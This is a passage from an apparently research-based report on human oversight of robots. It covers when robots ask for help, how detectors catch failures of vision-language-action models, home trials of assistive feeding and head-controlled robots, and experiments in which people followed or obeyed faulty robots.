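The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The user sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. Out of 10,000 past states, the 100 most novel and the 100 riskiest would have triggered a request. Because the two sets need not overlap, the total can reach nearly twice the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%.

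The conditions for giving control back to the robot are stricter than those for asking for help. The movement the robot proposes has to be close to what the person is doing, and the risk has to be below the median of its past states. A state riskier than 80% of past states would not trigger a request for help, but it would be too risky for the robot to take back control. Without this gap between the two thresholds, control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

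After training, the robot placed the ring in 73 of 100 attempts without help and in all 20 attempts with help. Removing either novelty or risk from the method lowered the success rate without help to 49%, so both seem to matter.

Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. With three of the methods, participants played a memory game, finding matching pairs of cards, until a chime told them that a robot needed help. With the fourth, they skipped the game, watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in. These are the averages per person:

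| Method | Times the person took over | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person watches and decides | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With the earlier methods SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, a robot asks for help when its movement is predicted to differ too much from the one the person would make. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots placed nearly twice as many rings as when people did nothing but watch. This is encouraging for a busy waiter or parent, but watching three robots is hard, and a person watching only one might have done better.

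Asking for help at the wrong moments can be worse than not asking. With SafeDAgger, people took over most often and the robots placed the fewest rings. Participants found the method frustrating because the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations.

Some participants knew nothing about robotics, but all of them practised first, and the researchers had told them to respond to the chime immediately. The simulation also waited for a keystroke whenever a person had control, so a slow response could leave the robots idle but could not make one drop a cup or hit someone with its arm.

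### Detectors for newer robots

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of unfamiliar ones. Because VLAs don't produce a short list of options for a person to choose from, researchers look for other signs of failure.

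*SAFE* detects failures from a VLA's internal activity, which tends to look similar across different tasks when the VLA is failing. A small additional network turns this activity into a failure score, and an alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction uses successful runs to set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of such runs will trigger a false alarm. This guarantee does not limit missed failures, since even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it.

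In simulation, the detector gave a failed run on an unfamiliar task a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested it on a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. In the examples they describe, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of its grip. That is soon enough to ask someone to pick up a dropped sponge, but too late to keep a dropped glass from breaking.

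Measuring such delays requires deciding when a failure begins. For *FailureSpot* (2026), people reviewed recordings frame by frame and marked the moment when the robot first clearly went off task, for example by missing the object or getting stuck.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs no examples of failure. A VLA typically plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the plans keep differing where they overlap, something is probably wrong. The detector also raises an alarm if the network's internal activity is far from any produced by its training data.

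They tested it on six real tasks with two different VLAs, at about 80 runs each. Each score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, across all possible thresholds, and a perfect detector would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. On a task with cups, the detector scored 0.93 with one VLA and 0.63 with the other. A maker that updates its robot's network should therefore test the detector again, even if the chores stay the same.

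Such scores are useful for comparing detectors, but a household has to use one threshold and accept its rates of missed failures and false alarms. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set limits on both rates. Their detector, VLA-TuG, learns from the part of a run before the failure, and an alarm counts as catching the failure only if it comes in time. The detector also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp, which would help an untrained person know what to look at.

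Both limits held in every certified test on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40–86% of tests, depending on the setting. That is far better than the 0–21% of earlier detectors, but it is a weak guarantee for a home robot, which will constantly encounter new objects and requests. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses the same problem by training and calibrating a detector on altered versions of scenes.

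Even a fairly good detector can annoy its owner. Suppose it misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful chores, and the robot does ten chores a day. The success rates below are those of Figure's robot in rented homes and DeepMind's on production lines:

| Robot's success rate | Failures caught per day | Failures missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are false |
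|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 24% |
| 96% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 86% |

The better robot raises about half as many alarms, but most of them are false because it fails so rarely. Detectors have to improve along with the robots, or people will learn to ignore the alarms.

These detector experiments measure whether an alarm is right, but not how people respond to it. Seligmann and colleagues say that handing control to a human operator is future work. Hoque's study of ten participants gives better evidence on this, but the participants had practised and were waiting for the chime.

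### When the robot is confidently wrong

A robot can't ask about a possible mistake if its calculations don't reveal one. In an example from Ren and colleagues, someone asked for "the soda" to go in the drawer. There were two sodas on the counter and two drawers below it, but only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, passed KnowNo's cut-off, so the robot did not ask. The person happened to want that option, so it counted as a success in the test. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the language model's bias towards top drawers.

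KnowNo also wouldn't catch a waiter robot that mistakes cola for tea, because every option on its list would be based on that error. Seligmann's detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, because the robot's plans stay consistent. ThriftyDAgger's five networks learn from the same demonstrations, so they can agree on a mistake.

Users therefore still need a way to correct the robot without being asked, such as the button in Kyushu. But they may be less likely to use such a button if the robot usually asks for help. If the robot has asked about the last three unclear orders, a customer could reasonably take its silence on the fourth to mean that it has understood.

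### When nobody answers

Hoque and colleagues suggest a much smaller budget for requests at night, when fewer operators are available. This would let people sleep, but a smaller budget raises the thresholds for asking, so the robot would continue alone in states where it would ask for help during the day. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), warns that withholding necessary help can undermine safety and the task. It would be better to keep the daytime thresholds and give the robot easier chores at night, or none.

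If a KnowNo robot asks in 40% of tasks and nobody answers, its guaranteed success falls from 85% to 45%. The unanswered tasks are at least left undone rather than done wrongly. Acting on its best guess instead would bring back the mistakes that asking is meant to prevent. In the kitchen tests, the best guess was wrong 38% of the time.

The robot also has to wait safely for an answer. It can freeze if it is holding a sock, but not if it is blocking a doorway, holding a full cup over a child or leaning on someone. A pan on the stove will also keep heating while the robot waits. The robot should therefore put down what it is holding, move out of people's way and turn off anything it turned on, without waiting for an answer. If nobody replies within a set time, it should give up the task and report what it left unfinished.

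A robot that asks for help because it is in an unfamiliar position may also be bad at putting down the cup it is holding. The routine it follows while waiting therefore has to be simple, and the maker has to test it from the awkward positions in which robots get stuck. In simulation, for example, the G1's arms often hit something as its fallback controller moved it to a standard standing pose.

It helps if robots ask early. KnowNo asks about a bowl before the robot picks it up, when waiting only delays the task, whereas a failure detector often raises an alarm when the robot is already holding something. If the owner is absent, a remote expert could answer instead, provided the maker has staff available at that hour. In Hoque's study, people helped robots in the order the robots asked, which would not be safe with robots that work around people.

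### When the user approves everything

*ASkDAgger* describes a robot that tells the user what it plans to do and that it is uncertain. This saves effort, because the user only has to say yes to a good plan. The method can also adjust how readily the robot asks, for example to catch a chosen share of its mistakes. But if the user approves every plan, the robot will make the same mistakes it would have made without asking.

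A person can choose from a list with little thought. When several answers are acceptable, Ren and colleagues show the options in order of the model's confidence, so someone who always picks the first one is returning the robot's own best guess. In the kitchen, that would have reduced correct plans from 87% to 62%, the same rate as if the robot had never asked.

The robot could also use those figures to detect the habit. It asked for help in 67% of tasks, and help corrected its plan in 25% of all tasks, so its first choice was wrong in at least 37% of the tasks where it asked. The chance that the first option is right ten times in a row is then at most 0.63^10, or about 1%. If a user picks the first option ten times in a row, the robot could stop treating the user's answers as a check and start listing the options in random order.

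With the 96% robot in the table, six in seven alarms are false, so a user who dismisses every alarm without looking is usually right. It would therefore be unfair to blame all of this on laziness. Telling people to pay more attention is unlikely to work for long while most alarms are false. Reducing false alarms would help more, as would showing users a picture of the two bowls instead of asking them to confirm the plan.

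### A failing task is not the same as a dangerous one

All these methods predict whether the robot will fail at its task. KnowNo counts a wrong option as an error, and ThriftyDAgger defines risk as the chance of not reaching the goal. *SAFE* learns from runs that researchers labelled as successes or failures. None of these methods accounts for how close a person is, or how fast and heavy the arm is.

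By these measures, the dancing robot in Cupertino would have counted as a success, while a robot hopelessly stuck with a towel could get the highest failure score without endangering anyone.

Sometimes a failure is also dangerous. Hoque and colleagues mention moving a fork or spoon close to someone's mouth as a familiar action that needs precision. But the program responds to a risk of 0.3 in the same way whether the robot might jam a ring against a peg or a fork against someone's gums. Gao and colleagues measure safety and task performance separately for a similar reason, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that robots working around people can't rely on their detector alone.

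Researchers could train a detector to predict danger instead of task failure, but they would need examples. *SAFE* let an arm fail 30 times at each task. Researchers can't let a robot hit people to collect examples, so they would have to use simulations, dummies and near misses.

The statistical guarantee is also too weak when an error could seriously injure someone. With 400 examples, conformal prediction can't guarantee an error rate below 1 in 401, or about 0.25%. For a robot that makes ten decisions a day, that allows an error every 40 days on average. Even this guarantee would require setting the cut-off at the lowest probability that any correct option received in the examples, which would probably make the robot ask about nearly everything.

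An error every 40 days is acceptable if the robot puts the wrong bowl on the table, but not if it burns someone. Physical hazards need a direct safeguard, such as the coffee robot's hand-detecting camera, that works whether or not the task is going well.

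## Assistive robots overseen by the people they help

A robot that feeds someone who can't move their arms has to bring a fork to that person's face. The person being fed is best placed to notice that something is wrong, but may be able to stop the robot only with their voice, their mouth or a small head movement. Several research groups have still made this person the robot's main overseer and tried this in people's homes.

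Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, describe a robot they developed at the University of Washington with Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, two men with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting the arms and legs). Schrenk died a few months before the first planned home trial, and Ko took his place.

### How the robot serves a bite

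The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, a hospital table or a tripod, with a camera on its wrist and a force sensor on its fork. Users control it through a web app on their own phone, tablet or laptop, by touch, stylus, voice or mouth joystick.

The arm starts above the plate, and the app shows the camera's picture. The user taps a piece of food, the software proposes three outlines of it, and the user picks one. The robot then skewers the food and lifts it to a resting position. If the fork is empty, the user sends the arm back for another try. Otherwise the arm moves in front of the user, finds their face with the camera and brings the fork to their mouth in a straight line. After the bite, the user tells the arm to move away.

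The user chooses the food and approves each stage, while the robot works out the movements. Users who want to do less can let the robot check whether there is food on the fork, whether a face is visible at the expected distance, and whether the bite is gone. Users can also pause the arm and retry a movement, or steer the arm with buttons in the app.

### Stopping a fork on its way to the face

The software keeps the arm about 30 cm from the face until the final approach, which runs at 12 cm/s. That gives the user roughly 2.5 seconds to stop the fork, a little more than in the earlier factory arm example. The user is also expecting the movement and looking straight at it.

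The app alone would still be a poor emergency control. Ko had to move his head around the fork to reach his mouth joystick after a bite. He clicked by sucking on a straw, which is a choking hazard while chewing. A man who used voice control couldn't give commands with his mouth full. The team therefore added an emergency stop, using a standard accessibility button made for people with limited movement, and mounted it where each user could reach it.

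Two other protections need no action from the user. The arm stops if the fork meets more than 1 newton of force (about the weight of 100 grams) near the face. It also stops if a monitoring program fails to send an "all clear" for half a second, in which time the fork could travel 6 cm. The force limit is low, but it works only after contact, which may be too late if the fork has touched an eye.

Over six meals outside the laboratory, people tried to use the emergency stop three times:

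- Ko pressed it when the arm made an unexpectedly large movement, and the arm stopped immediately.
- A researcher pressed it during a similar movement at another meal, but the press did not register. A colleague had to shut down the control software.
- A participant pressed it by mistake.

The monitoring program checks that the button is connected, but evidently that didn't guarantee that a press would get through. The team later replaced a worn adapter. After Ko's press and the mistaken one, researchers also had to restart the software before the meal could continue. Someone eating alone would have to wait for help after pressing the button, but not after pausing in the app, which is a reason to hesitate before using the button.

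To prevent the large movements, the team made the software reject any plan that turned the joints too far. During the next meal, this limit blocked the only route the robot could find in time, and a researcher had to raise it. The change reduced a physical hazard but caused an occasional task failure.

### Who fixed the problems

The six meals took place in a cafeteria, offices and a conference room. Five participants aged 42 to 62 and Ko, who was 43, chose their own food, such as pizza or salmon. All six needed a caregiver's help to eat, although two could sometimes feed themselves with special tools.

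| Person | Bites picked up | Problems the user fixed | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 of 19 (79%) | 8 | 1 | D |
| P2 | 24 of 37 (65%) | 2 | 10 | C |
| P3 | 31 of 45 (69%) | 7 | 7 | F |
| P4 | 30 of 34 (88%) | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| P5 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 5 | 1 | B+ |
| Ko | 14 of 18 (78%) | 3 | 2 | A |

Overall, the robot picked up food in 75% of attempts. Once it had a bite, it stopped where the person could eat it 94% of the time for P1 and every time for the others. Most failures were therefore failures to pick up food. For example, soft strawberries slid off the fork and pasta rolled away.

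The table counts missed bites separately from other problems. Users fixed 47 of the other problems and researchers stepped in 24 times, so users handled about two thirds. P4 fixed 22 of the 47, many of them pop-ups on his phone, and without his meal the users' share falls to 54%. Users typically pressed "retry" or chose the food again. Researchers moved plates, straightened the fork in the gripper and restarted crashed programs. A person with quadriplegia could not do most of these tasks alone.

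Some problems came from user mistakes or from automation meant to save effort. P1 pressed "back" by mistake while the fork was at his mouth. The arm retreated, then detected his face and automatically returned to it. P5 forgot she had to send the arm away, so the fork stayed at her mouth for about a minute while she talked.

Counting interventions alone would give a misleading picture of these meals. P4 intervened most often and gave the robot the highest grade, whereas P2 fixed only two problems and relied on researchers ten times. P1 fixed nearly everything himself and still gave a D, though his robot was slower and each bite took him about two and a half minutes. Grades from six people can't establish what makes a robot pleasant to use, but they suggest recording who had to intervene as well as how often.

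### Ten meals at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and ate all ten planned meals with it, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. An occupational therapist judged that his independence at meals had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a caregiver stands by to help occasionally.

The robot worked less well in the house than this suggests. It picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in only five of the ten meals, and delivered at least 80% by itself in six. Light from windows and lamps interfered with its face detection. Once it mistook reflections on Ko's forehead for faces, and a caregiver solved the problem by putting a cap on him.

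When the light was too poor, Ko steered the fork to his mouth himself, because he didn't want the robot moving on its own near his eyes. At first this took many separate movements. Then he worked out a resting position from which turning a single joint would bring the fork there, so he needed only one button. The researchers had not anticipated this solution, which let him control the most dangerous movement with very little effort.

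Ko's trust in the robot was well calibrated. He relied on it when its face detection worked and took over when it didn't.

### A robot steered by head movements

Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Independence in the Home*, had the user do much more of the work. Henry Evans, then 62, cannot speak and has quadriplegia after a stroke, but he can move his head and click a mouse button with his thumb. For seven days in his own home, he used a motion sensor on a chin strap to control a wheeled robot that had an arm.

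The robot moved when he tilted or turned his head more than 10° from its starting position, and it went faster the further he moved his head. Clicks switched between driving, moving the arm and moving the wrist. He could stop the robot by bringing his head back to the middle or by clicking to put the robot in idle mode.

Evans completed all 17 runs of the set tasks, which included scratching an itch, eating and working the blinds. In 13 of them, no researcher had to reset the robot or the objects around it. One task, which he repeated daily, was to move a blanket, wipe his face with a tissue and throw the tissue away. It took him about 16.5 minutes on the first day and just under 9 on the last.

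Because Evans controlled the robot with his head, it moved if he looked around the room without switching to idle. Spasms could move it too. When his legs shook, the sensor's readings sometimes drifted, changing the head position that meant "stop", and he could discover this only when the robot moved by itself. Clicking into idle with his thumb was therefore important for safety, because it did not depend on the angle of his head. By the fourth day he did it instinctively.

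### When extra autonomy helped

On the fifth day, Evans also tried a feature called Driver Assistance, which helps line up the gripper with an object:

movement = user's command + α × robot's suggestion

α ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how clearly one object is closest to the gripper. The program gives each object a score of 1/(1 + 5 × distance), and α is the difference between the two highest scores. If a can is 10 cm away and a cup 50 cm away, and the program measures in metres, the scores are 0.67 and 0.29, so α is 0.38. If both are equally close, α is zero and the robot doesn't help.

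The robot's suggestions can turn its base and change the height of its arm, but cannot drive it forward, extend the arm or rotate the wrist, so Evans still decided when to reach for something. The limits also guard against a wrong guess, since the nearest object may not be the one the user wants.

Driver Assistance cut the time the user took to fetch a drink can about three metres away by nearly eight minutes, or 70%. It helped this much because he had trouble judging depth at that distance. It saved almost four minutes on a task with a towel and one second on a task with two cups, but without it he knocked over a cup and needed a reset. With it, his ratings of mental demand and effort fell by four points on a seven-point scale, and he still felt in control. Because the comparison covers only three tasks by one person, it shows that such help can work but not how much it would help others.

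Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer home study, *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*. They worked for 12 days with a 39-year-old man who had never controlled such a robot. Sleeves on his forearms picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his paralysed wrists. Automatic help shortened a trip to the kitchen for an energy drink from 738 seconds to an average of 517, based on one run without help and two with it. For nearby objects that he could see well, he was sometimes just as fast without it. In one trial, the task took 75 seconds longer with help than without it, partly because the software mistook a cup for its lid.

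The robot drove itself to another room only while its user kept signalling "forward". If he relaxed, it stopped, and if he signalled a turn that conflicted with its route, his command overrode the route. This suits someone with limited movement because stopping requires no new action. The software also treated uncertain muscle signals as rest.

The robot slowed down when its laser sensor detected obstacles near its base, but nothing predicted collisions of the arm. After a steering error, the arm touched the man's torso without injuring him. The motors would stop if they met too much resistance, and a researcher stayed nearby. A researcher or caregiver could press the physical stop button on the robot's head. The man could relax or end the session by voice, but had no separate emergency button.

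### Why people want control, and why they tire of it

Schrenk said a feeding robot appealed to him because "it would be me feeding me". For a long time he had let only his mother feed him, and he sometimes chose not to eat. Ko disliked how some people fed him, and said he would rather take three times as long to eat than be frustrated during a meal. In the six meals outside the laboratory, participants generally felt more independent with the robot than with a caregiver.

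*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested how much control people wanted. Ten people with limited mobility ate fruit from an earlier version of the Washington robot. In one mode, they chose how the fork should pick up the food, and how and when it should approach their mouth. In others, the robot took over one of these decisions. Participants had no clear preference, even though making every choice took more effort than using a fully automatic robot.

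This is weaker support for user control than it seems. Ten people are too few to show that two modes are equally good. The researchers also deliberately added errors to some of the automated trials, but set up the robot so that any way of picking up food a participant chose would work, even though real users make poor choices too.

Participants said they would accept the robot missing the food about 30% of the time and making an error in bringing it to their mouth 25% of the time. Nanavati and colleagues recalculated the first figure with a different kind of average and got 20%. These answers concern robots that recovered after one try, so they don't mean that people would accept uncorrected errors, such as a fork hitting their cheek, at the same rates.

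Other users wanted far less involvement. One participant in the 2020 study wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another, who already owned a robot arm, estimated that steering it through one bite of fruit would take about 45 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes in the study. Evans thought the biggest limitation of his head control was its lack of automatic routines besides Driver Assistance. When the team discussed letting Ko define the obstacles around him, even he asked them to automate that task completely.

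Oversight also takes attention. Ko managed to eat while watching television, but not while working, because he had to monitor the robot. Tiredness can also reduce control. After a night without sleep, the man with the muscle sensors seemed to miss several prompts while the researchers were collecting his signals.

More autonomy is better when it removes work the user doesn't care about or can't do well, such as judging the distance to a can across the room, but worse when it takes away a decision that matters to the user or repeats a movement that isn't working. Ko wanted to be able to say "Just give me regular control" when that happened. A robot that never needed help would make much of this unnecessary, but the one in his house missed too many bites for that.

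### Becoming an expert in one robot

These men learned where their own robots failed and what to do about it, without needing to understand how the software worked. The man with the muscle sensors found that asking for a "cup with lid" worked better than "cup", and that objects had to be within the camera's view. Evans said the controls "become reflexive after a few days". This was possible because the men practiced often and a bad command produced a visible mistake within seconds.

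Such expertise is narrow. Ko's single-joint trick depends on the shape of his robot's arm and where the robot stands, so it would be of little use to the owner of a different robot. But this expertise can still make a user better at handling common problems than a trained engineer who has never used the robot to eat.

A casual buyer may never get as far with a robot as Evans and Ko, who both had strong reasons to persist when something went wrong. Evans also had years of practice. He had already operated a robot that fed yogurt to someone else when Park, Kim and colleagues published *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2016), and he later fed himself at home with the system described in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019). Ko helped develop the robot he used, and the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding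 robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) names him as a co-author of the research.

Some evidence suggests that beginners can learn the basics quickly. In laboratory tests reported in *HAT* (Padmanabha, Wang and colleagues, 2022), 16 people without disabilities and two with motor impairments completed tasks with few errors using an earlier head-worn control. The man with the muscle sensors was also a beginner, and the time he took to fetch a cup and drink from it fell by about 33 seconds a day. But researchers chose his gestures with him and retrained the software about twice a day, usually because a sleeve had slipped.

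In Ko's home, researchers also set up the robot, cut some of the food and monitored the software. A household that buys a robot would have to do most of this itself. Ko expected his caregivers to offer to feed him instead if setup took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

The buyer may also have a better alternative. P3, who gave the feeding robot an F, could already feed himself with a 3D-printed fork holder. He thought the robot would be more useful to people without such a tool.

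The three home studies cover 24 days and three men, with researchers involved throughout. They are good evidence that a person who can move very little can oversee a robot and correct many of its mistakes. A study of ordinary buyers would need to run for months without researchers in the house, and include people who stopped using the robot as well as those who mastered it.

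## People who followed a robot they had seen fail

Ko and Evans learned where their robots failed by using them every day. A waiter or visitor sees far fewer failures and may not act on them. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, people who had watched a robot lose its way still followed it a few minutes later when a fire alarm went off.

### A robot guide and a fire alarm

The main experiment in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) had 26 participants. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers were mostly college students and didn't know the purpose of the research. An experimenter asked each of them to follow a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher was steering the robot.

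The robot went straight to a conference room for half of the participants and performed badly for the other half, for example by entering the wrong room and circling twice before it found the right one. While each participant sat there with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit up in red. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit the participant had come in through.

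All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. But 13 is a small group. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, everyone would follow it in about 5% of groups that size.

The team then tried other kinds of failure on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it failed during the emergency, for example by pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture. According to R&D World, 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, count one fewer person leaving. They report that 27 of the 29 people who saw the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who saw no failure.

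Most participants (81%) indicated that following the robot meant they had trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this trust afterwards from their own behavior. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Many had not noticed the exit sign.

Following the robot to the back exit was not obviously a mistake, because the exit existed and the hallway that participants had come through was full of smoke. People in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, and a guide robot could help by breaking that habit. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because no exit was visible there. Most of the people the robot sent towards it did not leave the way they had come in, although some of them stayed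 where they were. But this was a small exploratory test, and people did start to doubt the robot. According to the paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only errors during the emergency persuaded anyone not to follow.

### A faulty home robot with odd requests

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants spend time in a home with a companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily, then made unusual requests. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 40 people took part in the university's "robot house". The robot asked them to pour orange juice into a plant pot, throw away a pile of unopened letters and log in to something protected by a password.

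The faults significantly changed how people perceived the robot but, in Wagner and colleagues' summary, did not stop them from doing what it asked. The university's announcement concluded that the vast majority of people will "blindly follow" a robot's requests.

"Blindly" is too strong a word for how these people followed the robot, because a guest in a research house can reasonably assume that the letters are props and that nobody will miss the plant. The requests also could damage someone else's property but not injure anyone, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have let a faulty robot lift a child. It does show that a person can think less of a robot and still do what it asks.

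### Later experiments that measured behavior

The Georgia Tech result surprised the researchers because in their earlier virtual experiments, people had been less likely to use a robot after it performed badly. In Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, people recruited online had to find their way out of two virtual mazes and could choose a robot guide for each. When the maze was a simulated emergency, one bad performance cut use of the robot in the next maze by 50%, according to Wagner and colleagues, and trust ratings fell by about as much. When only a bonus of up to a dollar was at stake, use fell by 30%. Some people kept using a robot they no longer trusted because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

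*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a newer virtual experiment in which a robot offered to lead people to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd run to the left, which gave them an obvious alternative.

| | No crowd | Crowd runs the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot had made no mistake | 75% followed | 45% followed |
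| Robot had made a mistake | 60% followed | Under 12% followed |

The robot's earlier mistake made people a fifth less likely to follow it when there was no crowd, and nearly three quarters less likely when there was one. People apparently remembered the mistake in both cases, but it affected their choice much more when they could see somewhere else to go.

The closest thing to a physical replication is *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), from Wagner's group. The researchers set off a smoke alarm during what participants thought was a different experiment, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, who took part alone or in groups, followed it. This confirms that people readily follow a robot guide in a real building, but not that they do so after seeing it fail, since the published summary doesn't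 mention an earlier failure.

No repeat of the Hertfordshire experiment has appeared alongside these studies, and the virtual studies differ from the physical one on how much a past failure matters. A robot's physical presence may explain part of this difference. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot was on a video screen.

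### Other reasons to follow a robot

Overtrust is only one possible explanation for these results, because people can also follow a robot for reasons unrelated to how reliable they think it is.

People may have followed the robot because the experimenter had asked them to and never withdrew the request. Some may have thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, found that half of their participants carried on with a tedious task under a robot's direction even after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's perceived authority seemed to matter more than its type of body. The Georgia Tech robot had a lot of authority too, because it flashed and was labelled as an emergency guide. But deference to the experimenter can't be the whole explanation, because people also followed the robot after an experimenter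 had told them it was broken.

Participants may also have guessed that the fire was fake, and some said they had. Ethics rules prevent researchers from putting anyone in real danger, and Wagner admits that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. However, Wagner and colleagues report that people followed the robot whether or not they had found the situation realistic.

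A field experiment avoids both problems. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a secure student dormitory, where it asked passers-by, who had not signed up for a study, to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did, so people don't automatically do what a robot asks. Groups let it in in 10 of 14 cases. When the robot was disguised as a food delivery, about 80% of people on their own let it in. According to Wagner and colleagues, 15 participants thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway, though they can hardly have trusted it.

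The results for groups are a warning for restaurants and care homes. Groups reacted better than lone customers to the coffee robot's errors, but here they were more willing than lone people to let a strange robot through a locked door. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves a decision to the others, may help to explain overtrust in robots. It also suggests that a feeling of real danger may make people keep relying on a faulty robot. That fits the difference between the physical and virtual experiments, but not the accounts of participants who said they had not felt in danger.

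The best-supported rival explanation is that people saw no better option. Many participants at Georgia Tech overlooked the exit sign, and giving people an alternative in the crowd experiment changed their behavior. Wagner and colleagues accept that following the robot may not have been trust, because their definition requires a person to know that they can choose an option whose outcome doesn't depend on the robot.

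A misbehaving robot is equally dangerous to someone standing next to it whatever the user's reason for not intervening, but the remedy depends on that reason. Reliability figures will not help a waiter who thinks stopping the robot is the manager's job, or an owner who doesn't know it has a stop button.

### Four ways a decision can turn out

Calibration depends on what the robot is doing as well as on what the person does:

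| | Person relies on the robot | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is right | Good reliance: the work gets done | False alarm: the person interrupts good work |
| Robot is wrong | Missed failure | Good intervention |

Users who trust a robot too little raise many false alarms, while those who trust it too much miss many of its failures. Excessive trust is related to what European law calls automation bias.

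People are well calibrated if they intervene more when the robot is more likely to be wrong. A single decision can't show this, because someone who always intervenes, or never does, will still sometimes be right. In the Georgia Tech building, people did not respond to the robot's earlier performance at all, but a few did respond to errors they could see during the emergency.

### Why careful users stop reporting failures

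Suppose a robot fails at 1 task in 100. Its user is attentive and flags 80% of the failures, but also flags 5% of the successes by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

correct flags = (failure rate × failures flagged) ÷ (failure rate × failures flagged + success rate × successes flagged)

= (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

In 10,000 tasks, the robot fails 100 times and the user catches 80 of those failures. The user also flags 495 of the 9,900 successes, so about six in seven of the 575 flags are false alarms. The failure detectors described earlier had the same problem, but a user can also be embarrassed by raising a false alarm.

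At ten tasks a day, this person flags something roughly every other day and is right about once every 12 or 13 days. There is a 22% chance that a new user's first ten flags will all be wrong. Each false alarm delays the user and may annoy whoever was waiting for the robot. Someone who never flags anything makes the right decision in 99% of tasks, compared with about 95% for the careful user, so if every decision counts equally, people learn from experience to stop checking.

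Most people would probably wait for stronger evidence rather than stop at once. Suppose the user now flags only 50% of failures and 1% of successes. The share of flags that are correct rises from 14% to 34%, so the user feels more competent. But missed failures also rise, from 20 to 50 in every 10,000 tasks.

Physical hazards make it harder to tell whether an intervention was needed. Everyone can see when a customer has been given cola by mistake, but if someone stops a robot's arm before it reaches a person's face, nobody can be sure that it would have caused harm. A good intervention can then look like a false alarm, both to the person who made it and to their manager.

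False alarms are still worth accepting when a missed failure would do enough harm. The careful user raises about six false alarms for each failure caught, so flagging is worthwhile if a missed failure is worse than six interruptions. That may be a close call for a wrong drink, but a blow to the head is clearly worse. Where such injuries are possible, an employer who complains about unnecessary stops encourages staff to let the robot continue when they should stop it.

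### Explanations, apologies and denials

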